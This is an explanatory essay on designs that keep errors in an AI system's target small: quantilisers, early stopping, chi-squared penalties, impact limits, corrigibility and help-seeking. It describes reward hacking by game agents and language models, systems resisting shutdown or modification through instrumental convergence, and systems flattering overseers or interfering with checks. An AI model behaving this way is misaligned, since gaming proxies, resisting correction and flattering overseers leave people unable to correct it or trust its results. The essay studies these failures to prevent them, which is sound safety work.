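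A narrow target can still be easy to hit if someone aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because people designed for it. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that aims skilfully at a slightly different target. It is also less reassuring if there are few chances to correct mistakes, since aircraft designers could crash many prototypes before they got it right.

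### Agents without one fixed goal

Arguments that value is fragile usually assume an agent that applies the same values everywhere. Some critics think that trained systems don't do this, and that an agent's utility should be written as U(s, c), where s is a state of the world and c is the context in which the agent evaluates it. Such an agent might want paperclips in one setting and staples in another, or begin a long plan and lose interest halfway through.

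These critics argue partly by counting. Suppose an agent rates each of three states as good or bad in each of four contexts. There are 2³ = 8 ways to rate the states if the ratings must be the same in every context, but 2¹² = 4,096 if they may vary. An agent chosen at random would therefore almost certainly have context-dependent values. But training doesn't choose at random, and the same reasoning would imply that networks never learn general rules, because irregular functions always outnumber regular ones.

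In the experiments described earlier, Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly consistent preferences, but Claude Sonnet 4 was erratic when asked about being disconnected.

Grace describes a related possibility she calls a weak pseudo-agent. A robot with a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so. She expects buyers to prefer such systems if full maximisers prove hard to control, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An inconsistent agent would also not necessarily become consistent by correcting itself, because removing one contradiction from its preferences can leave another.

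Jenner and Treutlein reply that the difficulty of the task matters more than whether the system maximises a utility function. If people want something that all of humanity has failed to achieve, a set of household reflexes would not be enough. A system that reliably achieves it must find new methods, and most of those will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

Shifting goals make an agent less likely to push one slightly wrong target to its extreme, but they don't give any agent a reason to make the future good. Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to whatever shapes the future, even if that is a crowd of AI systems with no settled aims. People can supply the steady aims themselves as long as they can still correct those systems.

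## Can a system be designed so that errors in its target stay small?

Nobody can yet write down a perfect target, so researchers have looked for designs that work acceptably with an imperfect one. The most direct approach is to limit how far the system pursues its target.

### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, proposed a design called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human worker might take, weighted by how likely the worker is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the best fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the worker, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to always picking the top-scoring action.

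Choosing from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was for the worker. Let D(a) be the worker's probability of taking action a, and c(a) the harm from that action that the proxy overlooks. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the worker's expected harm.

This holds however badly the proxy misjudges the harmful actions, because the limit depends only on how rarely the worker takes them.

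Suppose the help-desk staff write a new plan each morning, and the plans' proxy scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One plan in 10,000 is a disaster, such as wiping the customer records, and does 2,000 points of damage. In the worst case, the disastrous plan has the highest proxy score. The proxy is accurate for all other plans.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected true value |
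|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the staff) | 50.0 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 0.1% | 2 | 65.5 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 1% | 20 | 56.7 |
| 0.001 | 83.7 | 10% | 200 | −116.3 |

The top tenth gives the best result of the four. A full maximiser would choose the disaster every time. To set q well, though, the company needs to know roughly how often its staff cause disasters and how bad those disasters are.

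The bound also requires a limit on how far the proxy can *underrate* an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that without this limit, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. The proxy's average error across the staff's plans might be small only because large overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and the quantiliser picks from the plans that the proxy overrates.

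Carey tested quantilisers that learned from recordings of human play in three simulated games. Agents that maximised the proxy all gamed it. One, rewarded for moving a car to the right, parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game. In the pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

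MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can multiply with each choice. Ten choices in a row from the top tenth can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was for the worker. Quantilisers can also fail to find rare solutions. If a researcher would find a cure once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser will hardly ever propose it unless q is close to one in a billion, which is so small that the bound on harm is worthless. Someone replying in a reader thread on Forethought's newsletter also calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

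### Stopping at the fence

A developer can also train a system on the proxy in the usual way and stop before the true value starts to fall. The difficulty is knowing when, since nobody can observe the true value directly. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule from the same geometry as the walk across the field. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training stops when

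(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ sin θ,

where ‖R‖ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in its steepest direction.

In the field, the true objective was to go north and the proxy was metres north plus metres east. That makes ‖R‖ about 1.41 and θ 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1. On open ground the walker gains 1.41 points per metre and keeps going. Along the fence, which runs roughly east-south-east, the gain drops to 0.45, below the threshold, so the walker stops there, 2 metres north of the start, and avoids the decline.

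If the fence instead runs roughly north-north-west, gaining 2 metres of north for every metre of west, each metre walked along it would again raise the proxy by 0.45 and take the walker 0.89 metres further north. The rule still stops the walker, because it has to be safe for every true objective within 45 degrees of the proxy, and following the fence would reduce some of them.

In the artificial worlds where Karwowski and colleagues had measured how often true reward rises and then falls, this cautious rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. If the real angle is larger than θ, the system may do as badly as one that never stops early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, or from how much data went into a learned proxy. That seems feasible for a narrow task, but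 it is hard to see where a trustworthy estimate would come from for a proxy meant to cover most of what people value.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* defines a reasonable proxy by how it performs under ordinary behaviour. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions of some base policy, such as typical human driving. Elsewhere it may be wrong by any amount. The paper proves that

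gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the system's behaviour from the base policy's.

Suppose a system makes a single decision using a bell-curve proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true target. If it picks at random from the top half of options by proxy score, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.80, so the true gain is at least 0.25. If it picks from the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75, but the lower bound on the true gain is just below zero. The system might still do well, but the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

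The paper's training method therefore subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices that the trained policy and the base policy make in each situation, while this method also compares how often they reach each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar individual actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

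Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare extremes much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, the model that gives an absurdly high-scoring answer once in 100,000 tries had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Its chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

The table gives median true rewards over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
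|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalised systems closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, they closed only 11 percent. For the language model, an ordinary KL penalty reached 16.81, so the new penalty added little. All these figures use the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

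Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the guarantee is weak against a proxy whose errors fall in the worst possible places. They therefore train the system to do well under the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation. Their formula gives a somewhat tighter guarantee, raising the guaranteed gain in the top-half example from 0.25 to 0.28. Their systems also had better worst-case rewards than systems trained with the earlier method in all their test environments. But both guarantees no longer apply once a system enters a situation that the base policy never reaches, and a system built to do something new will probably enter one.

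### Holding the rest of the world still

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model reduced every attribute its proxy omitted. They also consider what would happen if it had to leave those attributes unchanged. In the recommender system example, content variety and community well-being would stay at 6 units each while revenue and engagement quality rose to about 3.7 each. The total value would rise from 16 to 19.5, close to the best possible 20, instead of falling to 14.1.

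The designers left well-being out of the proxy because they could hardly measure it, which also makes it hard for a robot to protect. Some researchers have tried to penalise changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

People could also keep revising the proxy, choosing at each check the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement quality at first, because there is so little of either. Once all four attributes stand at 5 units, none deserves priority and people should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round brings an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people check.

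The condition about waste is essential because a wasteful robot could ruin community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. In that case, the safest plan is to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If the robot may change only two attributes at a time, the one that offers the most value for its resources and the one that offers the least, the process converges on the best possible state.

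These results make a good case for frequent correction, and OpenAI's quick reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a practical example. But the results assume that at every check people can see the whole state of the world and know what matters most to them, and that the robot doesn't interfere with the checking.

### A rule for the next action

Carlsmith would rather not give a system its own goal for the long-term future, because even a system with exactly the right goal might take over the world to achieve it. He prefers a system that checks whether each available action follows the instructions and rejects those that don't.

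This is different from trying to maximise how many instructions the system follows in total. Someone with a strict rule against lying will refuse to lie today even if refusing leads them to tell five lies later. Similarly, the system should obey an instruction to shut down, even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. Some theorists object that such an agent's preferences are inconsistent over time and that it will lose out to more consistent agents. Carlsmith doubts that this disadvantage is large enough to matter much.

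He thinks this kind of motive can tolerate errors, and compares it to recognising a cat. How much error it tolerates depends on how the system chooses among the actions it accepts. For example, a system might consider a million plans for making money, of which 1,000 involve rogue behaviour, and wrongly accept 1 percent of the rogue ones. If it then picks an accepted plan at random, the chance of a rogue one is about 1 in 100,000. But if rogue plans are the most profitable and the system picks the most profitable plan it accepted, it will always pick a rogue one.

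Carlsmith recognises this as the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, and counts it among the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight the system should give the rule. If it gives the rule too little weight, it will break it when the gain is large enough, but a system that gives absolute weight to not lying may devote itself to reducing the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. He favours a large but finite weight, along with limits on which rogue actions are available to the system.

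Designers could avoid some of the tension by building systems that care only about short tasks, such as monitoring other systems for suspicious behaviour. But companies will also want systems that can make money over several years, and those systems will have some reason to resist interference.

### Would small errors correct themselves?

In 2017 Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, has a broad "basin of attraction", because a mostly corrigible system will help its overseers find its remaining flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility. Later versions should therefore be better than earlier ones.

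A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could work and how it could fail. Let e be the size of the system's error. Each round of correction removes a fraction c of it, and each upgrade adds 0.4:

new e = e − ce + 0.4.

Suppose a more flawed system helps less, so that c = 0.5 − 0.1e. An error of 3 then shrinks to 2.8 in the next round and eventually settles at 1, while an error of 5 grows to 5.4 and keeps growing. The edge of the basin is at 4, where correction and new errors balance.

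Christiano's claim holds only if the edge is far enough out that developers can start inside it, and if new capabilities don't push the system over it. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a correctable system is a better aim for now than one with perfect values, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, which would lead a capable system to resist being shut down or modified.

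A system that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want has a reason to stop deferring once it is confident, or to resolve its uncertainty in ways its overseers would hate, such as scanning their brains. Self-correction also works only on errors that somebody notices. If a system flatters its overseers a little and they like it, neither will see an error to correct.

### When the situation is new

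A correctable system still needs a way to detect when it should consult someone. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. A system trained on happy, smiling people should recognise that "happy" and "smiling" both fit its examples but extend them differently. It should keep both as candidate goals and work out which one its designers meant before it acts. The 2023 CoinRun study reported that an agent built on this idea learned to pursue the coin in the new levels without any new information about rewards.

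The coin was an easy case in one respect, because the designers knew what they wanted. For the patient on a ventilator, no existing intention settled the question. A system might list every sensible way to extend a concept and still need people to choose one.

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that some ambiguity will remain after any training. A coffee-making robot trained only on clear surfaces has no evidence about whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Minimax regret training could cover vases if someone thought to include them, but people can't anticipate every situation. Plaut wants the robot to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help.

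Recognising this was difficult even in CoinRun. Plaut and colleagues moved the coin and let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules had moderate success: asking when the agent was unsure of its next move, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent still running after a long time has probably missed the coin. If reaching the wall had done serious harm, that help would often have come too late.

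Plaut also explains why trial and error isn't enough. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that can learn only by trying them may find out too late which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor to ask can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which real systems can't do.

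A system with the wrong goal might choose not to ask for help. Plaut answers that asking for help should be part of training, where developers can build an agent that has a reason to ask because it is unsure of its objective. The agent would lose that reason if it became sure.

### Widening the domain in small steps

Developers can also extend a system's powers a little at a time, so that it only has to generalise slightly beyond what they have already tested. Each version can help them supervise the next.

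The benefit of taking small steps depends on how risk grows with step size. Suppose one big step carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If risk is proportional to step size, splitting it into ten equal steps gives each a 1 percent risk, and the total is almost the same. If risk grows with the square of step size, each small step carries a 0.1 percent risk and the total is only about 1 percent. Small steps also let people catch minor failures before they become major ones, which may be their greatest advantage.

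Critics reply that some abilities appear suddenly. A network learning to multiply might memorise answers for small numbers, then discover a general method that also works for far longer ones. The traffic agents that suddenly began parking on the slip road show that a harmful strategy can appear in the same way. Limiting how much a system's overall behaviour may change between versions doesn't fully solve this, because a dangerous change could affect only a small part of that behaviour.

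These are good reasons not to rely on small steps alone, but they hardly favour large ones, because a jump in ability does less damage if the system has few powers when it happens.

### What has been tried on language models?

Several of these designs have not been tested on language models or exist only as theory. Karwowski and colleagues tried their stopping rule in small artificial worlds, and Carey tried quantilisers in games. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support their remedies with theorems, and Christiano supports his basin with an informal argument.

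The quantiliser's bound also applies to best-of-n sampling, which is already in use. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most n times the model's own, as in a quantiliser with 1/q equal to n. This helps only if the model is fairly safe to begin with, and if an agent chooses this way at every step, the bound grows by a factor of n each time.

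In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a gentler version called soft best-of-n, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. They prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including ordinary best-of-n, the true value either keeps moving in one direction as the pressure rises or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm searches for the peak, if there is one, and they report that it outperformed standard best-of-n. It needs true ratings for a sample of answers, so it works only where someone can still judge the answers.

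*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the usual selection but penalises answers unlike those the model normally gives. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

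Some evidence also supports early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) instead stops training when scores on outside evaluations show that the proxy has become misleading. In its tests, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, but the training runs were all simulated.

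Language models also have some of the self-knowledge that asking for help requires. Plaut and colleagues gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions. The models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, so 90 percent confidence didn't mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Answers given with higher confidence were still more likely to be correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models.

In a further test, 12 models carried out 144 tasks with software tools. The researchers instructed them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Just telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut points out that the experiment had no comparison prompt that simply urged the models to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain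 all of the improvement. The instructions also work only when a model recognises the danger, so an agent that has confidently learned the wrong goal may see no reason to quit.
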